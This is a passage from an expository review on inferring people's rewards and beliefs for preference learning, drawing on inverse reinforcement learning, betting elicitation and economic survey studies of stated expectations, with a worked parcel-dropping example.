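
The fit can also find only beliefs that someone thought to include. In their continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters per belief, and they say that using more would require better safeguards against silly answers. If a Lunar Lander player thought that a thruster keeps firing for a moment after they release the key, the seven parameters might not be able to express this, but the method would still return the closest combination.

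The method also assumes that a person uses the same belief in every task. That is reasonable for the worker, whose single-bin and two-bin drops involve the same carriage, speed and movement. It's harder to defend when the new choice is of a different kind, since people may use different beliefs for different tasks.

Even if a learner infers a person's belief perfectly, the reward function may remain uncertain. Rawat and Rust point out that different reward functions can predict identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. A person who presses "left" to reach a door they think is on the left might want to get to the door, or might just like pressing "left". If the door is actually on the right, an assistant that plans with the true dynamics will go right if it infers the first reward and left if it infers the second. Reddy and colleagues avoided much of this problem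 in their simulation by assuming that reward depends only on where the user is. Real assistance needs a similar assumption because it almost always combines a reward inferred under a person's belief with the true dynamics.

### Learning rewards and beliefs together

Known rewards aren't always available, so some researchers have tried to estimate rewards and beliefs together. Wei and colleagues replace the training tasks with an assumption about how accurate the person's belief is. They choose the reward function and belief that maximise the average of

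log P(a | s) + λ log b(s′ | s, a)

where s′ is what really happened after each action. The left-hand term rewards explanations that fit the person's choices, and the right-hand term rewards beliefs that would have predicted the outcomes. If λ is 0, outcomes don't matter, and high rewards and optimistic beliefs remain indistinguishable. As λ grows, the belief has to match reality more closely, until the learner is effectively assuming that the person knows how the world works.

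With a large λ, the learner would infer that the worker holds the carry-forward belief, because parcels really do carry forward. That is correct for the worker, but the learner would infer much the same belief for a colleague who acted on the straight-down belief and kept missing. A large λ therefore suits experts better than people who may be mistaken. Wei and colleagues mainly wanted good performance from simulated robots, and found that a large λ helped. It made the learner pessimistic about situations missing from the data, so the robots learned not to rely on them.

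Marklund and Van Roy separate rewards from beliefs by using comparisons between clips instead of recorded actions. Their learner can distinguish the rewards within a clip from V, the person's estimate of what will follow it, because V depends only on the clip's final position, while a step's reward counts wherever the clip ends. If two clips end in the same place, V cancels out, and the choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way.

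The proof that false beliefs don't change the inferred goals assumes that the person's long-run preferences fit some reward function, and that the person ranks clips as if imagining how each would continue under one fixed set of beliefs. It also assumes that the starting position eventually stops mattering in the imagined future. The person's beliefs can then shift all the rewards by the same constant, but this doesn't change which future they prefer.

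Marklund and Van Roy checked this on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the same corner. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other thought it would reappear on the opposite side. They often chose different clips, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed a lot of data, about 15,000 comparisons, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place.

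The guarantee depends on people judging clips this way. They might instead judge each move by how far it falls short of the best one available. Marklund and Van Roy show that their method and the two alternatives they consider can all infer the wrong reward function when people judge moves that way and have false beliefs about the environment.

Clips also have an advantage over recorded behaviour because they can show outcomes. If the worker watches one clip of a parcel landing in the near bin and another of it landing in the far bin, she can choose between them without predicting anything. Her choice would reveal which bin she prefers now, though she may have wanted a different one when she dropped the parcel.

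Such comparisons also depend on how capable people believe the AI system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns from their choices. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. Someone who trusts the car's driving will prefer the cliff road, and someone who doesn't will prefer the long one, even if both want to arrive quickly and safely. In the paper's experiment, simple prompts about how capable the agent was significantly changed the preferences people gave. A learner that ignored these beliefs could mistake distrust of the car's driving for a preference for longer routes.

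The tennis study also relied on a known reward, but Rawat and Rust note that it had to restrict the form of the servers' beliefs as well. So known rewards help a great deal, but they don't determine a belief without some further assumption.

### Reading beliefs from bets

A bet is about the simplest task with a known reward, since nearly everyone would rather win money than not. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes using bets to find out what people believe, then using those beliefs to interpret choices where their preferences are less obvious.

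Suppose someone can bet on the next flip of a fair coin. If they bet on tails and the coin lands tails, they have a 45% chance of winning $1. If they bet on heads and it lands heads, the chance is 55%. Heads is the better bet. Someone who cares only about winning and still picks tails must think the coin has more than a 55% chance of landing tails.

To get an exact probability, the experimenter asks for q, the highest value of r at which the person would bet on tails, and then draws r at random between 0 and 1. (This is not the q from the parcel example.) If r is below q, the person bets on tails and wins $1 with probability 1 − r if tails comes up. Otherwise they bet on heads and win $1 with probability r if heads comes up. Someone who thinks tails has probability p does better betting on tails when p(1 − r) is greater than (1 − p)r, which simplifies to p > r. Their best strategy is therefore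 to set q equal to p, which reveals their belief.

Köszegi and Rabin imagine someone who chooses q = 0.5 before seeing any coin flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails in a row. These choices reflect the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that after a run of one result the other is "due". A much stranger explanation would be that the person enjoys winning on tails after heads and on heads after tails.

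Now the same person has just seen six heads and has to choose between two deals. The first gives them blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. The second swaps the fruits. They choose the first deal after six heads, the second after six tails, and have no preference between the deals if they have seen no flips. A learner that assumes they know the coin is fair can't explain these choices, because both deals give an equal chance of each fruit. But if the person thinks tails has a 55% chance after six heads, they chose the deal they thought more likely to give them blueberries, so they evidently prefer blueberries.

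The mistake can also cost people money. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, by Kőszegi and Rabin, describes a person who has just seen a coin land heads three times and chooses a bet paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The chosen bet is worth $2.50 less on average. A learner that copied this choice would repeat the mistake, but one that had worked out the belief behind the choice could help the person get more money.

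Reddy and colleagues use the same strategy. The learner measures a person's belief in a setting where the reward is known, then applies it to a choice where the reward is unknown.

### When a bet misleads

A bet reveals a person's belief only if money is worth the same to them whatever happens. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes an election expert who is sure that a candidate will win, but thinks the result would be such a disaster that money would no longer matter. The expert has no reason to bet on that candidate, so anyone watching the expert's bets would get the wrong idea about the election. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, because the value of money depends on the state of the world.

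In another of Baccelli's examples, a surgeon's wife is about to have an operation that he thinks has a 50% chance of success. If she lives, a sum x is worth x to him. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and it will be worth only √x. Suppose he can bet on her death or on an event that he thinks is only 10% likely and can happen only if she survives. With a prize of 100, the bet on the unlikely event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the unlikely event. With a prize of 9, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on her death. His beliefs are the same in both cases, but someone inferring them from his bets would reach opposite conclusions about which event he thinks is more likely.

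The inconsistency at least lets an observer see that something is wrong, but often there is no such sign. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, considers a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. Suppose she thinks he has a 50% chance and would value money twice as much if he recovered. She will bet exactly like someone who thinks the chance is 67% and values money equally either way. As in the earlier contest example, her choices depend on probability multiplied by value, so no number of ordinary bets on his recovery will separate the two.

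Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge the problem with the example of an investor who would be poorer, and so need money more, if the stock market fell. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs information about preferences beyond a person's actual choices, such as what they would choose if they knew that an event had a particular probability. Baccelli later argues, in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), that the problem can be solved even when the person cannot influence the event, which most of the literature had denied.

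Tsakas's solution is to have the woman bet on something else. Suppose that her husband is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so bets on the drug that pay only if he recovers will reveal her beliefs accurately. The same is true of bets that pay only if he doesn't recover. Say these bets show that she puts the chance that he took the drug at 60% if he recovers and 30% if he doesn't. If x is her probability that he recovers, the two cases have to average out to the known 50%:

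0.6x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 2/3. By Bayes' rule, the chance of recovery if he took the placebo is then 0.4 × 2/3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.53, which is her belief about his recovery without the drug. The method works only if she thinks the drug makes a difference and, once she knows the result, doesn't mind whether he took the drug or the placebo.

The worker's case is simpler, since money is probably worth the same to her wherever a parcel lands. But if her employer docked her pay for each miss, she might bet on missing as insurance.

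A bigger worry in the worker's case is that a bet may not measure the belief that guides her drops. Köszegi and Rabin's approach assumes that the belief behind a bet also guides the person's other choices, but placing a bet gives the worker time to think the question through in words. She might bet on the spot directly below the carriage and then, a minute later, let go of the parcel 2 m early. Her bet would then be a careful measurement of the belief behind her answers, and the learner would still have to look at her drops to find out what she was aiming for.

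## Taking the stated belief at face value

The worker's one-bin drops are useful because everyone knows where she wanted those parcels to go. Many choices have no such record. Most people choose a degree once, for example, and nothing they did earlier shows what they expected to get from it. A learner can still ask them what they expected and use the answer as b in the formula for Q. If the answer is the belief they acted on, the main thing left to infer is the reward.

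### Manski's case for asking

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists should take people's stated beliefs at face value. Economists usually assume rational expectations instead, which Manski finds implausible in most settings. For example, a student wondering whether a degree will pay off faces the same problem as economists studying the question, who still disagree about the answer.

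Studies make different assumptions about what students believe. Manski describes one study that assumed male students expect to earn the average income of earlier men with the same major, and another that assumed students know how income depends on ability. These assumptions affect what a researcher infers about preferences. If students ignore their own ability when predicting their earnings, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care how much a degree pays.

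Manski's other example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder, who can accept the split or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people value fairness. But a selfish proposer might also offer half for fear of a refusal. Manski works out the best offer for two kinds of proposer, one who wants only money and one who cares equally about both players' payoffs, under three beliefs about the responder. With $10 to divide, the offers are:

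| Believed chance that the responder accepts | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $5 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $10 | $5.00 | $6.67 |

An offer of $5 fits four of the six combinations, so the learner can infer little from it about the proposer's preferences. If the learner asks and believes the proposer's answer that a $5 offer has a 50% chance of success, it can conclude that the proposer is selfish, because only a selfish proposer offers $5 in the bottom row. A proposer who offers $5 and states the belief in the top row must be fair-minded. Asking doesn't help if the proposer states the belief in the middle row, since both kinds of proposer then offer $5.

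Manski wants people to answer with probabilities because a model of choice under uncertainty needs them. For people who can't settle on one number, Manski suggests asking for a range. Manski mostly assumes that the answers describe what people believe, but a learner can't assume that when a person's words and actions conflict.

### Inflation forecasts that people acted on

Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Inflation Expectations and Behavior*, tested whether people act on the forecasts they give in surveys. They asked several hundred Americans how much prices would rise over the next 12 months. More than 30 questions later, they offered the same people ten choices between two investments. Investment A paid $5,000 × (11% − inflation), so it would pay $300 if inflation were 5%. Investment B paid a fixed amount, from $100 to $550, depending on the choice. Someone who expected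 5% inflation and cared only about the average payout should have chosen A when B paid less than $300, and B when B paid more. In each survey, the researchers picked two people at random and paid them for one of their choices a year later.

People who forecast higher inflation tended to switch to B at a lower payout, as they should. Armantier and colleagues then used the forecasts to infer preferences, much as a preference learner would. Suppose someone forecasts 5% inflation but switches to B once it pays $250. They are giving up $50 on average for a certain payout, so they seem to dislike risk. Without the forecast, the same choice could equally come from someone who is indifferent to risk and expects inflation of between 6 and 7%.

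The same people took the survey again five months later. The researchers combined each person's inferred attitude to risk with their new forecast to predict where they would switch this time. The prediction was exactly right for 41% of the 502 people who had made coherent choices in both surveys, and within one step for 64%. If people had switched at random, it would have been exactly right for 16%. Predicting that everyone would switch where they did before would have been right for 22%. The model had an advantage over that rule because its predictions usually covered two neighbouring switching points.

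When people's forecasts changed between the surveys, their choices usually changed to match. The correlation was −0.49, which is negative because a higher forecast makes A less attractive. About a fifth of people changed their choices in ways their forecasts couldn't explain. These people tended to have less education and to score lower on questions about arithmetic and finance.

People may have remembered their forecast and picked the matching investment to look consistent. If everyone had done so, they would all have switched where a person indifferent to risk would, but around 60% or more switched somewhere else. Still, the setting made it easy to act on a forecast, since the payouts depended almost entirely on inflation. Armantier and colleagues claim only that people act on their forecasts when they have an explicit opportunity, not that the forecasts guide everyday saving and spending.

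### Investors who barely act on their forecasts

Real portfolios follow forecasts much more loosely. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) surveyed customers of the investment company Vanguard every two months from 2017 to 2020. They could also see the customers' Vanguard holdings, which averaged about $520,000 each. In 46,419 responses, an investor who expected shares to return one percentage point more over the next year had only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares.

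A standard benchmark for how much they should have held is the Merton rule:

share of portfolio in equities = (expected return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance)

Risk aversion is a number describing how strongly someone dislikes risk, so it is part of what a preference learner is trying to find out. If expected return rises by one point, the rule raises the equity share by 1/(risk aversion × variance) points. Share prices have had a volatility of about 20% a year, which makes the variance 0.2² = 0.04. Giglio and colleagues calculate that their slope of 0.69 would then require a risk aversion of

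1 / (0.69 × 0.04) = 36

Experiments usually find risk aversion between 3 and 10. Someone with a risk aversion of 4 would pay about 2% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that could raise or lower it by 10%. Someone with a risk aversion of 36 would pay about 8%, nearly as much as they could lose. A learner that took the forecasts at face value, and assumed that investors fully acted on them, would record this extreme caution as a preference.

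The amount these investors held in shares suggests that a risk aversion of 30 is wrong. Giglio and colleagues point out that if shares return six percentage points more than safe assets, someone with that risk aversion should have only 5% of their money in shares. The investors had 67.5%, which by the same rule implies a risk aversion of about 2. A learner that checked only how portfolios varied with forecasts would miss the contradiction.

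Some of the gap comes from errors in the survey answers, but correcting for them raises the slope only to 1.18, which still implies a risk aversion of 21. Giglio and colleagues attribute much of the rest to obstacles that keep investors from acting on their forecasts. Selling shares can trigger a tax bill, and people's holdings followed their forecasts more closely in tax-sheltered accounts than in ordinary ones. The corrected slope was 1.76 among investors who traded most, compared with 0.74 among those who traded least. It was also higher for people more confident in their forecasts. For investors who had a tax-sheltered account, traded and logged in often, and felt extremely confident, the slope reached 3.6. That implies a believable risk aversion of about 7, though the estimate is imprecise.

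A change in someone's forecast did little to predict when they would trade, but once they did trade, it helped predict whether they bought or sold shares and how much. A portfolio may therefore reflect decisions from months or years ago. A learner that pairs it with today's forecast could be using a belief the person didn't hold at the time, so a recent trade is better evidence than an old holding.

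### A belief carried weakly into action

Taxes and old portfolios can't be the whole explanation, because a similar gap appears in experiments that have neither. In *Insensitive Investors*, Charles, Frydman and Kilic (2022) had 300 people watch an imaginary stock pay dividends between $60 and $150 over 30 rounds. The stock switched between a good state and a bad one, and people had to guess from the dividends which state it was in. In eight rounds, they gave the probability of each possible amount for the next dividend and the most they would pay to receive that dividend. They answered both questions on the same screen and could earn money for either answer.

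If people fully used their stated beliefs, a 10% rise in the dividend they expected would have raised their price by about 10%. The estimated increase was only about 6% (a slope of 0.63 instead of 1).

Charles and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to turn a forecast into a price, so they lean towards a default price that feels normal for this kind of asset. In logarithms, and leaving out random error, their model is

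price = (1 − x) × default price + x × price the belief calls for

Here x measures how fully the person's action reflects their belief. It depends on how noisy their calculation is compared with how much the right price usually varies. If the two variances are equal, x is one half. In this model the person has only one belief, the one they state, but their action only partly reflects it.

A learner that ignores this can get the direction of a preference wrong. Suppose someone expects a dividend of $115 and will pay $97 for it, an expected return of 19%. Then the stock seems to enter its bad state, and she expects a riskier dividend averaging $105. With x at 0.63, her lower forecast brings her price down to about $92, and she takes off another dollar because she dislikes the extra risk. Her expected return at $91 is 15%. A learner comparing the two offers would infer that she likes risk, because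 she accepted a lower return for more of it. The same thing happened in the experiment. The returns people appeared to demand fell as the risk they perceived rose. When the researchers compared cases with the same expected dividend, the returns rose with perceived risk, showing that people disliked it.

In a second experiment, Charles and colleagues gave 300 new people the first group's reported beliefs as the true probabilities. The new group didn't have to work out the odds, and the slope rose to 0.88. The researchers conclude that people use a belief more fully when they don't have to form it themselves.

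Yang (2023), in *On the Decision-Relevance of Subjective Beliefs*, points out that the rise could instead come from errors in measuring the first group's beliefs. Such errors flatten the slope, and they disappear when the experimenter supplies the belief. Charles and colleagues also found a slope of 1.07 for people whose forecasts were close to the correct ones and 0.51 for the rest, and the same objection applies, since people who report their beliefs carelessly would look less accurate and less responsive. But reporting errors can't explain why the slope stayed below 1 when the experimenters supplied the beliefs.

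Yang's own experiment studied whether people know how to act on a forecast. The 1,200 participants predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, then divided $1,000 between an account that tracked the index and a safe one that paid 2%. Yang also showed them a made-up set of probabilities for the index's return and asked how they would invest if those were correct, and how sure they were that the best amount for them was within $20 of their choice. Since they already knew the odds, any doubt had to be about how to invest given those odds. Yang took this measure from Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive uncertainty*, which argues that such doubt underlies several patterns economists sometimes read as preferences.

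Investments rose with forecasts more than twice as steeply among people who were surer how to invest as among the rest. This held when Yang used a second forecast from each person to reduce the effect of measurement error. Yang also made the decision harder for a random group by describing the same two options as bundles of funds that magnify or reverse the index's movements. That group's investments followed their forecasts less closely, which is good evidence that confusion about how to act can by itself weaken the link between beliefs and actions. When Yang showed people an expert forecast, those who were less sure how to invest also changed their investments less for the same change in belief.

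For a preference learner, weak transmission adds another unknown, x. The slope between forecasts and holdings becomes x/(risk aversion × variance), so a slope of 0.69 fits a risk aversion of 36 with x = 1 and a risk aversion of 4 with x = 0.11 equally well. More data of the same kind won't separate the two. An x of 0.11 is also far below the 0.63 that Charles and colleagues found, so the confusion in their experiment probably explains only part of the Vanguard result. Some investors may also act on a different belief from the one they report. Liu and Palmer, for example, found that people who doubt their own forecasts rely more on past returns.

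### When a statement is enough

In the parcel example, a learner that takes the worker's statement at face value sets P(far bin) to 0.10, but it then has to treat four of her five one-bin drops as slips.

Weak transmission from belief to action does little to explain why the worker lets go 2 m early if she believes the object will fall straight down. Leaning towards a default could make her do so, but only if her default were to let go at least that early. An investor with weak transmission moves in the direction of their forecast but not far enough, while the worker's drops fit a different belief.

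Taking a stated belief at face value is more reasonable when the person chooses by the same kind of reasoning that produced the statement. The inflation study came close to this because people had time to think and each choice depended on the quantity they had just forecast. It also helps if the person is confident in the belief, as Wolff and Folli found in games, and knows how to use it. If there are no earlier choices with known goals, a statement may be the only evidence of what the person expected, and using it will often be better than assuming they knew the truth.

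A learner should take the stated belief at face value when, for example, a person writes a deliberate plan. Suppose a machine on the carriage will drop tomorrow's parcel, and the worker has to write down tonight where the machine should release it. She writes "directly over the near bin". She can't rely on her feel for the moving carriage, so she has probably used the belief she gives when asked, that a dropped parcel falls straight down. The parcel will land in the far bin, as it did when she dropped one by hand, but this time the learner should conclude that she wanted the near bin.

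## Treating the statement as a noisy reading of one belief

A learner can use both the worker's statement and her drops by assuming that she has one belief about where parcels land and that both are imperfect readings of it. The readings may disagree, as two thermometers in the same pot may, and the learner should give more weight to the more accurate one. If it instead took her statement at face value, it would have to treat most of her drops as slips, and if it used only her drops, it would discard what she said.

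### Combining the two readings

In this model, the worker's belief produces both her releases and her answers. Either can go wrong, and an error in one has nothing to do with an error in the other. Bayes' rule then gives

P(belief | drops, statement) ∝ P(belief) × P(drops | belief) × P(statement | belief)

where ∝ means that the learner rescales the results to sum to one. The last term depends on her report reliability. Suppose this is 0.8, so that she describes her belief correctly 80% of the time, whichever belief she holds. Her answer, "straight down", is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely if she really believes it. A drop with a known goal is still 9 times as likely under the belief it fits.

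If the learner starts with even odds, her statement alone makes the odds 4 to 1 against carry-forward. One drop released 2 m before the bin multiplies the odds for carry-forward by 9, and the full record of five drops multiplies them by 729.

| Evidence about her belief | Odds for carry-forward | q | P(far bin) = 0.1 + 0.8q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her statement | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Her statement and one drop | 9 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
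| Her statement and all five drops | 729 to 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

One drop outweighs the statement. After five drops, the statement makes no visible difference, and it would need a reliability of 729/730 to cancel them out.

The reliability of 0.8 is an assumption, and the true value could be much lower. In the pendulum study, only 5 of the 24 students who caught and released the ball well drew a roughly correct path. If their actions showed what they believed, the reliability of the drawings was about 0.21.

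How reliably people state their belief can also depend on which belief they hold. A common mistake is weak evidence of what someone believes if many people who believe otherwise also make it. Perhaps 95% of people who believe in a straight fall say so, but half of those who expect parcels to carry forward also say "straight down" because it sounds right. The answer is then only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times as likely from someone who believes in a straight fall, and the statement alone gives P(far bin) = 0.38 instead of 0.26.

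### Rounding, random error and bias

When the worker answers by marking a spot on the floor, the learner can be more specific about what might go wrong:

reported carry = believed carry + bias + random error, then rounded

Random error changes each time she answers. Bias is the same in all her reports. Rounding happens when she marks the nearest convenient spot.

Suppose she believes that parcels carry 2 m, but her reports have a bias of −1.5 m and a typical random error of 0.3 m, and she rounds them to the nearest half metre. About 60% of her marks will be at 0.5 m, and nearly all the others at 0 or 1 m. By averaging many marks, the learner can remove most of the random error and become very confident that she believes they carry 0.5 m, which is 1.5 m too short.

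The learner can't detect the bias from her marks alone, because someone who believed the carry was 0.5 m and had no bias would make the same marks. It needs another reading of the same belief, such as her single-bin drops. Rounding is easier to handle, since the learner can treat a mark at 0.5 m as meaning anything from 0.25 to 0.75 m. But coarse rounding can hide small changes in a person's answers and so make them look more certain than they are.

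### Why repetition adds little

Suppose the learner asks the worker the same question five times and she says "straight down" every time. If it treats the five answers as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds against carry-forward by 4 five times, or by 1,024 in total. That outweighs the factor of 729 from her drops. Her q falls to 0.42 and P(far bin) falls from 0.90 to 0.43, so the learner now favours the near bin because she repeated her answer.

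Her answers are independent only if each mistake has its own cause. If she learned the phrase at school, or always pictures a stationary carriage, that one cause produces the same wrong answer every time the learner asks.

The learner can fix this by splitting her errors into two kinds. Suppose there is a one in six chance that she has a lasting bias that reverses all her answers, and a separate 5% chance of a slip on each answer. A single answer is still right with probability

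(5/6 × 0.95) + (1/6 × 0.05) = 0.80

But five identical answers now have only two likely explanations. Either she believes in a straight fall and has no bias, or she believes in carry-forward and has one. The five answers favor a straight fall by a ratio of (5/6)/(1/6) = 5, only slightly more than the ratio of 4 from a single answer, and a hundred more identical answers would leave the ratio at 5. With all five drops included, the odds for carry-forward are 729/5, or about 146 to 1, and P(far bin) is 0.89.

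Distances work the same way. Say her drops suggest a carry of 2 m with a typical error of 0.2 m, and the average of nine marks suggests 0.5 m. If each mark has an independent random error of 0.3 m, their average has an error of 0.3/√9 = 0.1 m. The usual way to combine two such estimates is to weight each by one over its squared error, which gives the marks four times the weight of the drops and an estimate of 0.8 m. If the learner also allows for a bias shared by all nine marks, typically 1 m in either direction, the weight on the marks falls sharply and the estimate becomes 1.94 m.

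Rewording the question helps only if the new wording removes the cause of the bias, for example by making clear that the carriage is moving. Drops can also share an error, such as a constant reaction delay. A learner that treats them as independent will then be too confident in what it infers from them.

### Statements in words

People seldom state their beliefs as distances. "It might land under me" and "it must land under me" both describe a straight fall, but the second expresses much more confidence. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) developed a way to score sentences like these against beliefs inferred from actions.

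Their participants watched a player move through a maze, looking in boxes for the keys needed to reach one of four gems. Some participants wrote sentences about what the player believed, and others rated how likely some of those sentences were to be true. The researchers then built a model to predict the ratings.

A language model first translates each sentence into a formal claim about the probability the player assigns to something. Each belief word has a minimum probability, which is 0.20 for "might", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". "The player believes that box 3 is empty" is therefore true if the player thinks the chance that it is empty is at least 75%.

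The rest of the model uses inverse planning to infer the player's goal and beliefs together, allowing for how the beliefs change as the player looks in boxes. A sentence's score is

P(moves | sentence is true) / [P(moves | sentence is true) + P(moves | sentence is false)]

A sentence scores 0.8 if the moves are four times as likely when it is true as when it is false, and 0.5 if they are equally likely either way.

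In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, so "the player believes that box 3 is empty" scores above 0.5. The player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3, and the score drops. The score for "the player initially believed that box 3 was empty" drops less sharply, because the player might at first have been sure that box 3 was empty or might only have thought box 2 was the better one to try first.

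The model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human ratings. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version that assumed the player already knew where the keys were, so the raters were allowing for false and uncertain beliefs. The researchers chose the thresholds to fit these same ratings, which favours the full model, but they report that it still beat the simpler versions when they chose settings unfavourable to it.

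Ying and colleagues used sentences from onlookers, so they tested whether a claim about someone's belief fits that person's behaviour. When the worker describes her own belief, her sentence is also evidence, and a learner can interpret it with the same thresholds. Suppose the learner starts with five equally likely levels for her confidence in a straight fall, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, which average 50%. "I believe it falls straight down" fits the top two levels and, with a report reliability of 0.8, raises the average to 70%. "It might fall straight down" fits every level except 0%, so it raises the average only to 59%.

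This assumes the worker uses these words as the raters did. Ying and colleagues note that thresholds can shift with context, and a cautious person may say "might" about something they are nearly sure of. A learner with examples of the worker using the same word about other things could adjust the threshold for her.

### When the belief itself varies

So far, the worker's belief has stayed fixed while her reports varied around it. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, tested whether beliefs themselves vary, using games with two players and two actions each. In the main sessions, 110 students said how likely their opponent was to choose a particular action and then chose their own. They did this five times for each of six games, with other games in between. They got no results until the end, and their opponents had already moved, so they gained no new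 information between rounds.

Even so, a student's highest and lowest answers for the same game differed by an average of 25 percentage points in one role and 21 in the other. If the answers follow a bell curve, a spread of 23 points over five answers means each one is typically about 10 points from the student's average. If the errors are also independent, the mean of the five would have a typical error of about 4.4 points, so repetition would help.

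At least some of the variation in students' answers reflected variation in the beliefs that guided their choices. In the role with the simpler payoffs, a one-point rise in a student's stated belief changed the chance that they would pick a given action by 0.4 to 1 point, even among beliefs that all favoured the same action. If students had held steady beliefs and reported them carelessly, the changes in their answers wouldn't have predicted what they did.

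Friedman and Ward also compared this variation with noise in the choices. They predicted how often each student would choose each action in two ways. The first fixed the student's belief for each game at its median and allowed noisy choices. The second used every stated belief and assumed the student always chose the best action for it. They then measured how far each prediction was from how often the student actually chose each action.

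| Average prediction error | Role with varying payoffs | Role with simpler payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Only choices are noisy | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Only beliefs are noisy | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Guessing at random | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The two did about equally well, and the gap in the right-hand column came from four students who nearly always chose the worse action for their stated belief. Noise in beliefs therefore seems to matter about as much as noise in actions, the only kind most models include. But students stated each belief just before acting on it, which may have made their statements and actions agree more than usual. Asking about beliefs also changed how students played in the role with varying payoffs. Play in that role didn't change in sessions that went through the same stages without the belief questions.

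Wolff and Folli's idea that people make a fresh estimate each time they are asked would explain why their answers vary. In their example, someone asked repeatedly about a fair coin will always say 50%, but the same person asked about a football match might say 60% now and 33% on the way home, after remembering that a top scorer is injured. In one experiment, they asked participants for the same probabilities again after a seven-second pause, with no new information, and many gave different answers.

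On this account, a person is more inconsistent when their estimates vary more widely. Suppose an option is worth choosing when its chance of success is above 50%, and a person's estimates average 60%. If the estimates typically vary by 10 points, 16% of them fall below 50%. If they vary by 20 points, 31% do. A choice and a statement based on separate estimates would disagree 27% of the time in the first case and 43% in the second.

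If a person's estimate varies from moment to moment, a learner can average many statements to find out what they usually believe, but their choice came from the estimate they had when they made it. A statement made close to the time of the choice is probably better evidence of that estimate, provided that asking for it doesn't change the choice.

None of this does much to explain the worker, who gives the same answer every time. Repeating a question reveals only errors that change between answers, because a bias shared by all the answers doesn't widen their spread. Friedman and Ward allow for random reporting errors, but they assume that the errors average out to zero.

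### Correcting investors' forecasts

Investors' forecasts are a good test of how much a correction for survey error can achieve, because theory predicts how strongly the forecasts should affect people's holdings. *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares* (Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 4,414 Vanguard customers aged 55 or over. It asked what return they expected from American shares over the next year, and how likely the market was to be higher, and at least 20% higher, in a year. One underlying forecast should produce all three answers, so the researchers could use mismatches between them to estimate the errors.

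Their model includes all three kinds of error. People had to give expected returns in whole percentages and choose probabilities from a fixed list, so the model treats each answer as a range. The list left out 50%, which people tend to overuse. The researchers also found a bias, with many people expecting a positive return but giving the market less than a 50% chance of rising. On average, they answered as if the market had to gain about 4% to count as "higher".

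The random error was very large. A typical error would turn a forecast of 6% into 14%, a difference of 8 points, while people's underlying forecasts typically differed by only 6 points. The share of the variation in stated forecasts that comes from real differences in belief is therefore roughly

6² / (6² + 8²) = 0.36

If someone's forecast is 10 points above average and the learner knows nothing else about them, its best guess is that they really expect a return 3.6 points above average.

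Ameriks and colleagues measured how much the share of a person's money held in stocks rises, in relative terms, when the return they expect is 1% higher. The Merton rule predicts a 1% rise, but the raw answers gave 0.017% and the corrected ones 0.058%. The correction also strengthened the links between stock shares and both perceived risk and risk tolerance. The researchers describe the overall effect as a doubling, but the corrected links are still about 5% of what theory predicts.

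The correction may have missed some bias. The model assumes that the errors in a person's three answers are independent, so if a cheerful mood raised all three, the shared error would look like a real belief. But shared bias would have to make up about 94% of the variation in the corrected forecasts to explain why the link is 0.058 when theory predicts 1. Ameriks and colleagues also think leftover noise would have to be implausibly large to explain this.

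The pattern of the results is also evidence against noise. In theory, risk tolerance should have the same effect as expected return, and perceived risk should have about twice that effect in the opposite direction. The estimates roughly fit these proportions, but all of them are far too small. Ameriks and colleagues show that this would happen if people moved only about 5% of the way from the average portfolio to the one their own beliefs and tastes imply. Most of the gap therefore seems to arise between belief and action, like the weak transmission described earlier.

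### Why an experiment found a stronger link

Beutel and Weber (2025), in *Beliefs and Portfolios*, found no such gap in hypothetical portfolio choices. The share people put into stocks responded to their expectations about as strongly as the Merton rule predicts. Beutel and Weber surveyed about 4,000 people in Germany in 2020 and gave randomly chosen groups different facts about the stock market, such as its past performance or the level of share prices relative to company earnings.

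One reason for the difference is that a hypothetical choice has none of the obstacles, such as taxes, that Giglio and colleagues found in real portfolios.

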